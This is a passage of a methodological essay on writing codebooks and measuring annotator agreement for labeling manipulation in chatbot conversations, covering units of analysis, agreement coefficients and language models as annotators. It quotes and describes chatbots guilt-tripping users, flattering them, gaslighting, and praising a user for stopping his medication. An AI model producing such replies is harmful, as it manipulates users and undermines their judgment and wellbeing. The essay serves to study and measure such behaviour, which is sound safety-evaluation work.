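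The entry also correctly classifies the two replies that the earlier rule about the word "alone" got wrong. A chatbot that says it is happy on its own presents no one as hurt, while one that asks a user how she can leave after everything it has told her implies disloyalty. Another team could reasonably require an explicit request, which would lead them to find fewer guilt trips. If both teams publish their entries, readers can see why the rates differ.

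Annotators who follow a codebook perfectly can still mislabel cases if it leaves out an exclusion. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates this with a full definition of protest that excludes violent events and a codebook that omits this rule. The simulated human annotators follow the codebook without error, so they all count violent events as protests. The simulated language model makes the same mistake and adds random errors. Because they all share the mistake, no agreement coefficient would expose the missing rule.

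Entries can also be too broad. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) includes instructions for language models that draft codebooks, which count a category as defective if it would cover most of the text. "Emotional appeal" would have this defect for companion chatbots, since it covers guilt trips, curiosity hooks and many sincere expressions of warmth.

### Rules for close rivals, and examples of ordinary talk

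Much of the annotation key that Smith and colleagues published in October 2026 consists of rules for telling similar categories apart. The key has 16 strategies for labeling the 1,927 messages that users wrote in reply to the team's manipulative chatbot. Annotators use "manipulation questioning" for a direct question about the chatbot's motives, such as "are you trying to manipulate me". They use "bias/agenda callout" when a user accuses the chatbot of steering her throughout the conversation. Annotators can give a message two labels, but they can combine "normal response" only with "passive/short response", so they can't mark the same message as both cooperative and resistant.

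Some gaps remain in the definitions. Manipulation questioning is a question about one moment, while a bias callout is an accusation about the whole conversation, so "Have you been steering me this whole time?" fits the first in form and the second in scope. The key separates commands to stop manipulating from commands to stop using a certain style, but the paper's example of a command to stop manipulating, "I need objective advice, not flattery", could easily be about style. Short refusals such as "just declining" count as passive responses, which the paper groups under "non-resistant engagement". Even if annotators followed that rule consistently, readers would misunderstand the resulting percentage, because few people would expect that category to include refusals.

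Annotators also need to see ordinary conversation. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025), five students labeled 220 conversations from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, balanced between manipulative and non-manipulative ones. The students said that without enough non-manipulative examples, they would risk overestimating manipulation. This is plausible, since someone who has just read many guilt trips may start to see them in harmless remarks, but the students did not test it by labeling a less balanced set. Their feedback on which categories were hard is also difficult to use, because the main text lists feigned innocence among the hard categories and an appendix lists it among the easier ones.

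A half-and-half mix is good for training but can lead annotators to expect manipulation too often, since most real conversations contain none. A team could follow it with a practice set in which manipulation is as rare as in the real transcripts. Annotators learn nothing about where guilt-tripping ends from plainly harmless text such as a soup recipe, so the most useful negative examples are near misses, like the remark about the father's ride to the hospital.

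### Choices that change the counts

Two teams can use the same entry on the same transcripts and publish very different rates, partly because they label different units of text. Suppose the woman and her companion exchange ten messages each, every reply has two sentences, and only the final reply contains a guilt trip.

| Unit | Units containing a guilt trip | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 of 20 | 5% |
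| Reply | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Conversation | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All three rates are correct. A developer measuring how often the model writes guilt trips needs the rate by reply, while a regulator measuring how many conversations expose someone to one needs the rate by conversation. Neither rate can replace the other. In 100 conversations of ten replies each, 20 guilt-tripping replies make up 2% of all replies. If each occurs in a different conversation, the rate by conversation is 20%, but if they fill two conversations, it is 2%.

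The rate by conversation also rises with length. A model that guilt-trips at random in 5% of its replies will do so at least once in about 40% of ten-reply conversations and 92% of fifty-reply conversations. But a few very long conversations can dominate the rate by reply. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied how chatbots respond to people who are distressed or seeking help. Half of their 47 Replika transcripts had 30 turns or fewer, but the mean was 564.

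The unit being labeled has to be large enough to contain the evidence for the category. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2025) labeled psychological defenses, such as denial, in emotional-support chats. The clinical scale they used distinguishes about thirty defenses, but telling them apart takes evidence from different times and situations. They therefore labeled seven broader levels that a reader can recognize from a single conversation. Similarly, a labeler can identify a guilt trip in one reply, but may need to see weeks of conversations to identify a campaign to turn a user against her friends.

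In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates using two units of analysis. They labeled each message by what it did, such as asking for code. To judge whether ChatGPT had met a student's expectations, they looked at whole exchanges, because the expectation appears only in the earlier messages.

#### How much context annotators see

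An annotator who sees only "I'll wait here alone" can't know that someone is leaving. Chu and colleagues showed annotators up to four earlier turns, and found that agreement was stable when they showed 8, 12 or 16 instead. This suggests that four turns are enough for their categories, which describe immediate responses such as giving advice or validating a feeling. Four turns would not be enough to judge a companion's message "You promised you'd stay tonight" if it refers to a conversation from last week.

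Na and colleagues let annotators read everything up to the message in question but nothing after it. The rule is sensible for manipulation too, because a user's angry answer could make a harmless reply look worse. The researchers also provided a "needs more information" label, which 35 of 2,336 messages received. Without such a label, annotators have to guess, and no one can tell the guesses from confident judgments.

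#### One label or several

Ammari and colleagues allowed only one label per message. If a student asked for code and also expressed frustration, the coders labeled whichever they thought was the message's main function. The researchers acknowledge that the counts therefore cover only main functions. Using one label kept each student's weekly totals easy to interpret, but it undercounted functions that tend to accompany others.

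Apologies are a good example because the study's main finding is that they were the strongest predictor of students using ChatGPT more the following week. In one of the paper's examples, a reply apologizes for "the confusion" and then gives a corrected explanation of a data structure. If the same apology had come before two pages of code, the reply could have been put in a different category, so the finding is about replies in which the apology stood out.

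The dinner reply would also lose one of its two labels. In the earlier example of 100 replies, 5 contained both guilt-tripping and a curiosity hook. If annotators always chose guilt-tripping for those 5, the measured rate of curiosity hooks would fall from 15% to 10% even though the chatbot had not changed.

Allowing several labels preserves this information but makes agreement harder to score. In Chu and colleagues' study, two of the authors each assigned a primary label and an optional secondary one. Counting only primary labels, agreement was 0.66 between the two authors, and 0.70 and 0.59 between a model annotator and each author. When any overlap with a secondary label counted as agreement, the scores rose to between 0.70 and 0.81. The paper's introduction gives a single range of 0.59 to 0.81, which mixes the strict and lenient scores.

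Khanna and colleagues instead had annotators first decide whether a conversation was manipulative and, if it was, select all the techniques that applied from a list of 11. Agreement was only 0.429.

#### Yes-or-no labels and scales

A scale can distinguish a hint of hurt from an outright accusation. But a 2 on a bare scale from 0 to 3 may mean different things to different people. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends tying every point to concrete examples and asking one question at a time. For guilt-tripping, the points might be:

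- 0: "Have a lovely evening."
- 1: "I'll wait here alone."
- 2: "I'll be so lonely if you go."
- 3: "You're abandoning me again."

Someone still has to choose a cutoff before reporting a rate. The dinner reply counts if the cutoff is 1 but not if it is 2. Researchers who publish all the scores let readers try both. A yes-or-no label is simpler to apply, but then the codebook's author chooses the cutoff for everyone.

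### Revising the entries

A codebook usually goes through several rounds of revision. In each round, two or more people label the same transcripts separately, compare their labels and sort the disagreements by cause. They do this before anyone rewrites the definitions because some disagreements aren't caused by the wording.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* sets out a procedure for cases where a model annotator disagrees with existing human labels. A reviewer reads five to ten disputed texts and considers four possible causes:

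- The model broke a clear rule.
- The existing label is wrong or inconsistent.
- The wording of the codebook is at fault.
- The codebook needs a decision about the concept that nobody has made.

The team rewrites an entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of the disputed texts. In the codebook for news reports of political violence, the entry for "other" defined the category mainly by what it excluded. Under the revised entry, a report belongs in "other" if it gives too little information about the attacker and target, or if the event fits no other category. The revised codebook also has a stricter rule for assassinations, under which an unexplained body no longer counts unless the report indicates that someone singled out the victim. On reports not used in the revision, the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other".

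The paper did not rewrite the entry for another weak category. Human annotators had labeled near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on fighters, so rewriting the entry to match those labels would have copied their inconsistency.

When the wording is the problem, the right change depends on what annotators can distinguish. If they keep labeling threats to forget the user as guilt-tripping, the team can move those threats into their own category. If annotators can't tell guilt from pity, the team can merge the two categories. Otherwise, the team can keep both categories and redraw the boundary between them, as the rival rule in the entry above does.

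Merging categories makes labeling easier but can hide a difference that matters later. Over ten rounds of 100 turns each, Chu and colleagues merged and split categories until they had seven for the chatbot's responses. One combines pushing back, setting a boundary and referring the user elsewhere. But they also found that GPT-4.1 increasingly set boundaries or referred distressed users to outside help instead of pushing back, a shift the combined category can't show.

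#### From 0.62 to 0.72

O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, went through the cycle more than once. They searched chat logs for signs that programmers expected a chatbot to do something it couldn't, such as open a web page. Their first codebook had 11 categories, and agreement on 29 conversations was only 0.52. One category covered users who seemed to think the chatbot could check whether a program worked, but the coders couldn't agree whether asking if code "works" implied that belief. The team kept only the eight categories that had clear examples. The one for running programs now requires the user to refer explicitly to running code or to ask for its literal output.

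Three annotators then separately labeled 30 other conversations. Their pooled kappa, a measure of agreement over all eight categories together, was 0.62. Two disagreements arose because someone missed a phrase, and required no change to the codebook. Others concerned "algebra", the category for treating the chatbot as a calculator. One annotator included requests for an equation, while the other two counted only requests to solve one. The team added an exclusion for requests that only ask for an equation, and pooled kappa rose to 0.72.

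The second figure comes from the same 30 conversations, after the annotators had discussed them and written a rule to settle one of the disputes, so a rise in agreement was to be expected. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.83.

### Why the final test needs new transcripts

An agreement coefficient is evidence about a codebook only if the annotators worked independently. Annotators who discuss their labels can reach full agreement even with a vague codebook, because a junior colleague may give way or someone may change a label to end the meeting. Suppose two annotators disagree about 20 of 100 replies and settle all 20 in a meeting. They now agree on all 100, but if the rules they added in the meeting address only half of the causes of disagreement, they can expect to disagree about roughly 10 of the next 100.

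O'Brien and colleagues recognize the problem at a later stage of their study, where they warn that three coauthors' checks were not independent codings. Each coauthor checked 100 conversations while looking at labels that the first author and a model had already assigned. The coauthors' agreement with the first author was between 0.91 and 0.97.

Testing a revised codebook requires new items as well as new annotators. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) had two new model annotators apply its revised codebook to the same 46 items that had exposed the faults in the original. The paper does not count this as validation, because the revisions were a response to those items. A rule written to fit every disputed reply in a sample could still fail on new replies.

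Smith and colleagues revised their key on 30 conversations, then had three annotators independently label a fresh random sample of 20. Agreement was 0.82, or 0.85 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels. This is much higher than when two of the researchers labeled the chatbot's tactics, though what users openly write may simply be easier to classify than how a chatbot is influencing them.

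Even this test provided little information about rare categories. The command to stop manipulating appeared in only 8 of the 1,927 messages, so a random sample of 20 conversations would contain less than one on average. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their 30 conversations so that every category had at least two likely examples. A team can use a random sample for the overall figure and a deliberately chosen one for the rare categories.

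Using new transcripts in every round measures progress more accurately. Na and colleagues trained two annotators on ten new dialogues at a time. Agreement was 0.496 in the first round, fell to 0.426 after they simplified the procedure, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667. It was 0.639 on the full set of 200 dialogues, so most of the improvement lasted. But during that final stage both annotators had access to suggestions from the same software, which may have made their labels more similar.

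The final data should also exclude practice transcripts. For *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), annotators worked out their rules on a separate set of 400 posts. The strongest test of a codebook would use new annotators as well as new transcripts, because annotators who attended every meeting may remember decisions that the codebook leaves out. The coders who worked from the published summit codebook had no such memories.

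Rules can still change after the test. O'Brien and colleagues had already finalized their codebook when they noticed that a model annotator was not counting links that users supplied as reference material without telling the chatbot to open them. The team had meant such links to count as expecting internet access, so it clarified the instructions and relabeled the candidates for that category. This added the label in 105 cases and removed it in 14.

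## Agreement between human annotators

To find out whether a codebook works, researchers have several people use it to label the same transcripts separately, then compare their labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that annotators label the same way.

| | B: manipulative | B: not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| A: manipulative | 2 | 4 |
| A: not manipulative | 4 | 90 |

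Two annotators labeled 100 replies, and each flagged 6 as manipulative. Between them they flagged 10 different replies and agreed on only 2 of these. Their raw agreement is 0.92 because they also agreed on the 90 replies that neither flagged. If each had flagged 6 replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 89 of the 100.

### Four ways to allow for chance

Agreement coefficients subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The common ones share a formula:

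coefficient = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything lower. *P*ₑ cannot be observed directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that it follows from a model of how people would have assigned the labels, and that each coefficient uses a different model.

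Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. Chance agreement, *P*ₑ, is the agreement expected if each annotator labeled at random but at their own usual rate. If they flag shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the replies, *P*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Both annotators flagged 6%, so chance agreement is 0.887 and kappa is 0.29.

Fleiss's kappa works with any number of annotators and assumes that they all flag replies at the same rate, *p*, calculated from their pooled labels. Chance agreement is then *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Cohen's and Fleiss's kappas are equal here because both annotators flagged the same number of replies. If A had flagged 30 replies and B only 10 of those 30, Cohen's kappa would be 0.41 and Fleiss's 0.38.

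With three or more annotators, observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree. Wang and colleagues had three people decide whether each of 4,000 film dialogues was manipulative. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues and split two to one on the other 1,085, where one pair in three agrees. Observed agreement is therefore (2,915 + 1,085/3) / 4,000, or 0.82. About 66% of the individual labels were "manipulative", so chance agreement is 0.55. Fleiss's kappa is then 0.60, matching the published 0.596.

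Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Here, *D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200, without replacement, will differ. With 12 "manipulative" labels, that probability is 11.3%. The annotators differed on 8% of replies, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.113, or 0.29. With yes-or-no labels and a large sample, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa, but alpha can also handle missing labels and treat a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement.

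Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, presented AC1 as a more stable coefficient. Gwet assumed that annotators agree by chance only when they guess, and that they guess less when nearly all the labels are the same. For yes-or-no labels, the expected chance agreement is *P*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of "yes" labels averaged across annotators. In the example, *P*ₑ is 0.113, so AC1 is 0.91.

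If both annotators had flagged the same 46 replies and cleared the same 46, and each had again flagged 4 that the other cleared, raw agreement would still be 0.92, but most of the coefficients would change.

| Measure | Chance model | 2 joint flags, 90 joint clears | 46 joint flags, 46 joint clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator labels at her own rate | 0.29 | 0.84 |
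| Fleiss's kappa | All annotators share one rate | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two labels drawn from one pool | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Luck only when guessing | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Kappa and alpha differ so much between the two samples because manipulative replies are much rarer in one of them. In the sample where half the replies are manipulative, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5, and the annotators did much better than that. Chance agreement rises to 0.887 when only 6% are manipulative, so the annotators could exceed it by at most 0.113, and 8 disagreements were enough to remove most of that margin.

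### Annotators who choose several labels

If annotators can give a reply more than one label, they may partly agree. One annotator might label the dinner reply as both guilt-tripping and a curiosity hook, while another chooses only guilt-tripping. MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", gives partial credit for such overlap.

MASI multiplies two numbers. One is the Jaccard index, the number of labels the annotators share divided by the number that either of them used. The other is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in some other way, and 0 if they have nothing in common. For the dinner reply, the score is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. If the second annotator had chosen guilt-tripping and an appeal to pity, the score would be 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. MASI doesn't correct for chance, but researchers can use it inside alpha to measure how much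 two sets of labels differ.

Another method of measuring agreement treats each category as a yes-or-no question and counts matching answers. This gives annotators credit for every category that neither of them used. Two annotators who differ on one of seven categories would match on the other six and score 0.86. Adding 13 categories that neither of them used would raise their score to 0.95 (19 of 20), even though their labels hadn't changed.

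Menzner and Leidner illustrate shared omissions that don't matter with a drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. People who disagree about which it shows still agree that it shows no other animal. They give an engineer's checklist of possible aircraft defects as a case where shared omissions do matter, because the engineer has to inspect each part before leaving its box empty. Annotators with 20 categories of manipulation, however, may not consider all 20 for every reply.

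The choice of coefficient can make this problem worse. In Menzner and Leidner's method of combining categories, a category that nobody used has no effect on an overall kappa, but in an overall AC1 it counts as perfect agreement and gets the largest possible weight.

### Which coefficient to trust

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend always using AC1. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, and one question was whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. For that question, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. Zec and colleagues consider the kappa misleading because the evaluators agreed about most of the trials.

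The published counts suggest that the low kappa was appropriate. One evaluator classified four trials as randomizing communities, another six, and the third none. All three agreed on 48 of the 57 trials, so their ten "community" labels fell on the other nine, and only one trial received two. The AC1 reflects how often the evaluators' labels matched, but nobody could have relied on these evaluators to find the trials that randomized communities.

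A similar problem arises in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media. Two annotators checked samples from each stage of the analysis and judged most items correct. In some samples, one annotator marked every item correct and kappa fell to 0.000. The paper attributes this to the skewed labels and treats the high raw agreement and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. But in those samples, high agreement doesn't show that this annotator would have noticed an error.

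AC1 can be misleading for these 100 replies. If annotator B had cleared them all without reading them, kappa would be 0, but AC1 would rise from 0.91 to 0.94. If each annotator had flagged 6 replies at random, AC1 would still average about 0.87. Menzner and Leidner note that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label independently of each other.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when a sample contains only one or two manipulative replies. The coefficient then depends almost entirely on those replies, and a low value could come from careless annotators or from careful ones who had almost nothing to find. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample.

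A safety evaluation usually aims to find rare replies, so kappa or alpha is the better main figure. A team can make the coefficient more stable by adding transcripts that are likely to contain manipulation, as long as it reports that the coefficient describes this mixture. It should also report agreement on each label. In the first example, each annotator flagged 6 replies and they shared 2, so the other annotator agreed with about 33% of each one's "manipulative" labels and 96% of their "not manipulative" labels. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, then publishing it with the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Otherwise, researchers could calculate several coefficients and publish only the highest.

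### Agreement in *ChatbotManip*

Contro and colleagues published both alpha and AC1. Their seven paid annotators had earned a perfect score on a screening test that required them to match tactics to definitions, complete a difficult English comprehension task and label an example conversation. For each conversation, they then rated eight statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Seven statements concerned the tactics taken from Noggle's entry, and the eighth said that the chatbot was being manipulative in general.

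The annotators found manipulation in 84% of conversations where the model was instructed to use a manipulative tactic, but in only 10% of those where it was supposed to help. The 10% may include false alarms as well as real manipulation.

To measure agreement, the researchers had three annotators read each of 100 conversations.

| Label | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.61 | 0.80 |
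| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Emotional blackmail is the second most reliable tactic by AC1 but the third least reliable by alpha, as one would expect if annotators rarely saw it and rarely agreed on where it occurred. Contro and colleagues identify gaslighting and guilt-tripping as the categories with weak agreement, which fits the AC1 scores. By alpha, however, negging is the least reliable and gaslighting is the third most reliable.

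For gaslighting, AC1 is noticeably lower than alpha. This can't happen with yes-or-no labels, because AC1's estimate of chance agreement is never above 0.5 and alpha's is never much below it. Contro and colleagues probably calculated the coefficients from the seven-point ratings, with alpha counting close ratings as partial agreement. If so, annotators often differed on how strongly a conversation involved gaslighting, and the 0.24 overstates their disagreement about whether it involved gaslighting at all.

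Although agreement on gaslighting was weak, annotators found it more often than any other tactic when the model was instructed only to persuade, about twice as often as fear enhancement (27%) or guilt-tripping (26%). Contro and colleagues define gaslighting in terms of self-doubt and reliance on the manipulator, which may explain both the high rate and the weak agreement. A good argument against someone's view of nuclear power also makes her doubt her judgment, and if the argument comes from a chatbot, she may ask it for more. The finding would be more convincing if the annotators' instructions had excluded honest counterarguments.

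### The same pattern in other datasets

People agree more on whether manipulation is present than on which kind it is. For *CLAIM*, the study of courtroom dialogue, four researchers labeled the dataset themselves and later measured their agreement on 100 dialogues. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was. Alpha was 0.41 for the techniques.

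The last two figures come from fewer than 100 dialogues, or about 60 if the sample resembled the whole dataset, because the researchers asked those questions only about dialogues they had labeled manipulative. The figures therefore exclude dialogues in which one annotator saw a technique and another saw no manipulation. The researchers had also consulted language models' suggestions while labeling the dataset, which could have given them similar labeling habits before they measured agreement.

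Wang and colleagues' agreement coefficient of 0.596 likewise covers only the yes-or-no question. Seventeen students labeled the dialogues, and the researchers avoided giving the same pairs of students the same dialogues, so that two people with similar tastes couldn't dominate the result. But the 4,000 dialogues are those left after a quality review of 4,876, and the coefficient might have been lower for the full set.

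The best evidence on how agreement varies between categories comes from a study of emotional support. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, adapted a codebook that psychologists had developed for conversations between couples. Three annotators met twice a week to label a shared sample, compare disagreements and revise the definitions. By the end, kappa ranged from 0.34 for "situational appraisal" (encouraging someone to see their circumstances differently) to 0.94 for "presence" (offering to be there for someone). Presence is easier to recognize from wording than situational appraisal, which can be expressed in many kinds of sentence.

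The overall MASI score was 0.390. The paper describes MASI as a distance, so a lower score would mean closer agreement, but it lists the score with the kappas as a measure of agreement. Readers can't compare the score with an alpha unless they know whether it is a distance or a measure of agreement, and whether the researchers corrected it for chance.

When two people later labeled replies from a chatbot, agreement was lower for five of the seven categories that readers can compare in the paper. Agreement on "validation", telling someone that her view or behavior is reasonable, fell from 0.61 to 0.16. The material was different, so the drop doesn't prove that the annotators had forgotten their rules. But it shows why a team labeling one kind of text should be careful about quoting agreement measured on another.

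One annotator found validation in 14.8% of replies and the other in 40.7%. If those rates held for the replies they both read, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.40, even if the stricter annotator had flagged only replies that the other also flagged. Star and colleagues conclude that the category's boundary is ambiguous. Different thresholds would explain much of the disagreement, and a codebook can address them with examples of how much approval counts as validation. The ambiguity matters for a taxonomy of manipulation because validation is close to flattery and sycophancy. Star and colleagues found that one model used more validation when it seemed to register more distress in the user, but they rightly treat this result as less certain than others because agreement on the label was low.

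### Thresholds and small samples

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed labels for ranges of kappa: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a guide. Zec and colleagues cite Landis and Koch for a simpler rule, under which values above 0.6 show high agreement and values below 0.4 show discordance, so a kappa of 0.29 would count as discordance rather than "fair" agreement.

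Krippendorff is stricter, advising researchers to rely on labels only when alpha is at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. None of the seven tactics in *ChatbotManip* reaches even 0.667.

Labels such as "substantial" don't suit AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. A paper that called agreement on emotional blackmail "substantial" because its AC1 is 0.76 would mislead readers, since the category's alpha is 0.24.

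The agreement a team needs also depends on how it will use the labels. If one model guilt-trips people in 30% of its replies and another in 3%, fairly noisy labels will still reveal the difference. An app that warns a user about a particular reply needs much more reliable labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes a proposal to replace universal agreement thresholds with replication, in which a second group of annotators repeats the work and researchers check how well the results hold up.

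High agreement can also have bad causes. James warns that tight deadlines push annotators toward superficial judgments, which may raise agreement. Annotators in a hurry might all flag the word "alone" without considering what the chatbot meant.

#### How much one label can change

A coefficient is an estimate from a sample, and for rare categories it can be very imprecise. In the example with 2 joint flags, changing one of B's 200 labels could move kappa from 0.29 ("fair") to either "moderate" or "slight". Kappa would rise to 0.42 if B had also flagged one of the replies that only A flagged, and fall to 0.13 if B had cleared one of the 2 replies that both flagged.

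A confidence interval shows how uncertain a kappa estimate is. For the kappa of 0.29, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.65, which includes both no agreement beyond chance and agreement that many researchers would consider high enough to publish. For the balanced sample, with the same number of replies, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95. Zec and colleagues' interval for the kappa of 0.042 runs from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value of kappa.

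The agreement table for *ChatbotManip* has no confidence intervals. It is based on 100 conversations, and if annotators found a tactic in only 10 of them, those 10 largely determine the tactic's agreement coefficient. The difference between 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.24 for emotional blackmail is therefore not meaningful, and even the difference between negging and gaslighting may be due to chance. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many conversations.

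### Whether disagreement is error

Suppose three annotators disagree about whether the dinner reply is guilt-tripping. One skimmed it and missed the word "alone", and another read the line as a joke. The third once had a partner who talked like that and recognized it. Only the annotator who skimmed the reply has clearly made a mistake, but an agreement coefficient counts all three labels the same way.

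James describes a growing body of research that treats disagreement between annotators as information about the text and its readers. On this view, researchers should keep the full distribution of labels, such as "two of five annotators saw guilt-tripping", instead of reducing it to one answer. James also cites research that found large differences between countries in how people label hate speech in English. Labels for manipulation probably vary at least as much, since families and cultures have different ideas about what people owe one another.

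Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied how ordinary users see manipulative behavior in language model outputs. They showed 11 short scenarios to each of 34 adults. In each scenario, a user made a request and received two possible replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. Participants didn't know about this difference when the researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

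Thirty-one participants recognized brand favoritism when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending products. Only 19 recognized padding when the chatbot gave a needlessly long answer to a simple coding problem, and 17 recognized excessive flattery. All participants were between 18 and 29, and many studied computing or a related subject, so the counts may not apply to other users.

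The interviews suggest several reasons for the differences. Participants expected chatbots to be polite and thorough, so they took flattery for courtesy and padding for helpfulness. Some cared only whether the answer was correct. Others trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One participant, who rated her own knowledge of AI as 1 out of 5, said that if the chatbot estimated she was in the top 1 or 2% for intelligence, she would assume it was right.

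Some participants changed their minds. In another scenario, a user announced that he had stopped taking his medication and the chatbot praised his courage. One participant found this heart-warming, but felt deceived once she considered the more responsible reply. Another said she would not have noticed the flattery if nobody had pointed it out. It makes sense to call their first answers mistakes, because they had missed something. They may also have been agreeing with the interviewer, who explained the dark pattern to anyone who had not noticed it.

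Another participant understood the flattery and described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". More information would not have changed this judgment. He and the researchers disagreed about whether pleasant manipulation is objectionable, and whoever writes a codebook can settle that only by choosing a definition.

A team can separate some mistakes from differences of opinion by having annotators label the same replies again a few weeks later. Labels that change at random contain noise, but an annotator who gives the same unusual answers twice probably has a different standard. The team can then decide whether to overrule her based on its codebook or whether her view represents users it cares about.

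### The case for settling disputes

In adjudication, annotators discuss disputed items until they agree, or a more experienced person decides. This works well when the codebook has an answer that an annotator missed. Evaluations often need a single label for each item, because a developer has to decide whether to train the model to avoid a reply, and a researcher testing a detector has to decide whether its answer was correct.

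*Move Fast and Mend Things* follows a sensible order. Its annotators worked independently, and the researchers measured their agreement before the annotators resolved their differences to produce a reference set. The main danger of adjudication is that one confident person's opinion becomes the official answer, so a team should also keep the original labels.

Some qualitative researchers object to agreement coefficients altogether. Braun and Clarke argue that in reflexive work, where the researcher's own perspective is part of the analysis, there is no single correct reading for two people to converge on. A high coefficient might show only that both had received the same training. This is a good reason not to require a coefficient in an essay about how it feels to be manipulated by a companion chatbot. The objection is weaker when a study publishes counts, because readers will assume that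 someone else could reproduce them.

In Shi and colleagues' partly interpretive study, at least three researchers coded the interviews and settled disagreements in meetings. The paper reports how many people recognized each pattern but gives no agreement coefficient. One would have been useful, because deciding whether someone "recognized" a pattern takes judgment. For example, one participant said that a chatbot's personal question had crossed a line, but the researchers did not count this as recognition because he did not call it manipulative. The paper's totals also conflict. It gives an average of about 7.5 recognized patterns per person, but its overall rate of 82.9% would be about 9 of 11.

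### What is lost when only agreed items remain

Many teams discard items on which annotators disagree. *CLAIM* tried to include only dialogues on which most of its researchers agreed. Wang and colleagues published one version of their dataset with all 4,000 dialogues, labeled by majority vote, and another with only the 2,915 on which all three annotators agreed.

The version of the dataset limited to unanimous labels leaves out 27% of the dialogues, and the manipulation in those that remain is easier to name. Two annotators agreed on at least one technique in 76% of the dialogues that a majority considered manipulative, compared with about 87% of the manipulative dialogues in the unanimous version. A detector tested only on the unanimous version would therefore probably look better than it is.

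Filtering also changes which kinds of manipulation appear in a dataset. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of replies with brand favoritism and with flattery, and annotators notice each as often as Shi and colleagues' participants did. Three annotators would unanimously flag 76% of the brand favoritism but only 12.5% of the flattery, so brand favoritism would seem six times as common as flattery in the filtered dataset. A majority vote would keep more of the flattery but still label half of it harmless. If manipulation must be hidden by definition, these rules remove the cases that fit the definition best.

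Averaging ratings keeps every item but can hide disagreement between annotators. To train their detectors, Contro and colleagues averaged the ratings for each conversation and counted a tactic as present if the average was at least 4. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, a tactic rated 7, 3 and 2 would count as present even though two of the three annotators disagreed that it was there. Most conversations didn't have several ratings to average, because the 553 conversations received only 719 reviews in total. Publishing each annotator's ratings would let other researchers apply a stricter or looser rule and see how much the reported rates depend on the rule.

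## Language models as annotators

Moore and colleagues used a Gemini model to label all 391,562 messages in their logs. With 18 codes for chatbot messages and 10 for user messages, this took roughly five million separate judgments. A person making one every ten seconds would need about seven years of full-time work.

### From a codebook entry to a label

Each prompt gave Gemini one code from the codebook, with its definition and examples, followed by the message to label and the three messages before it. Gemini had to write a short explanation, quote the words that supported its decision, and give a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakably present).

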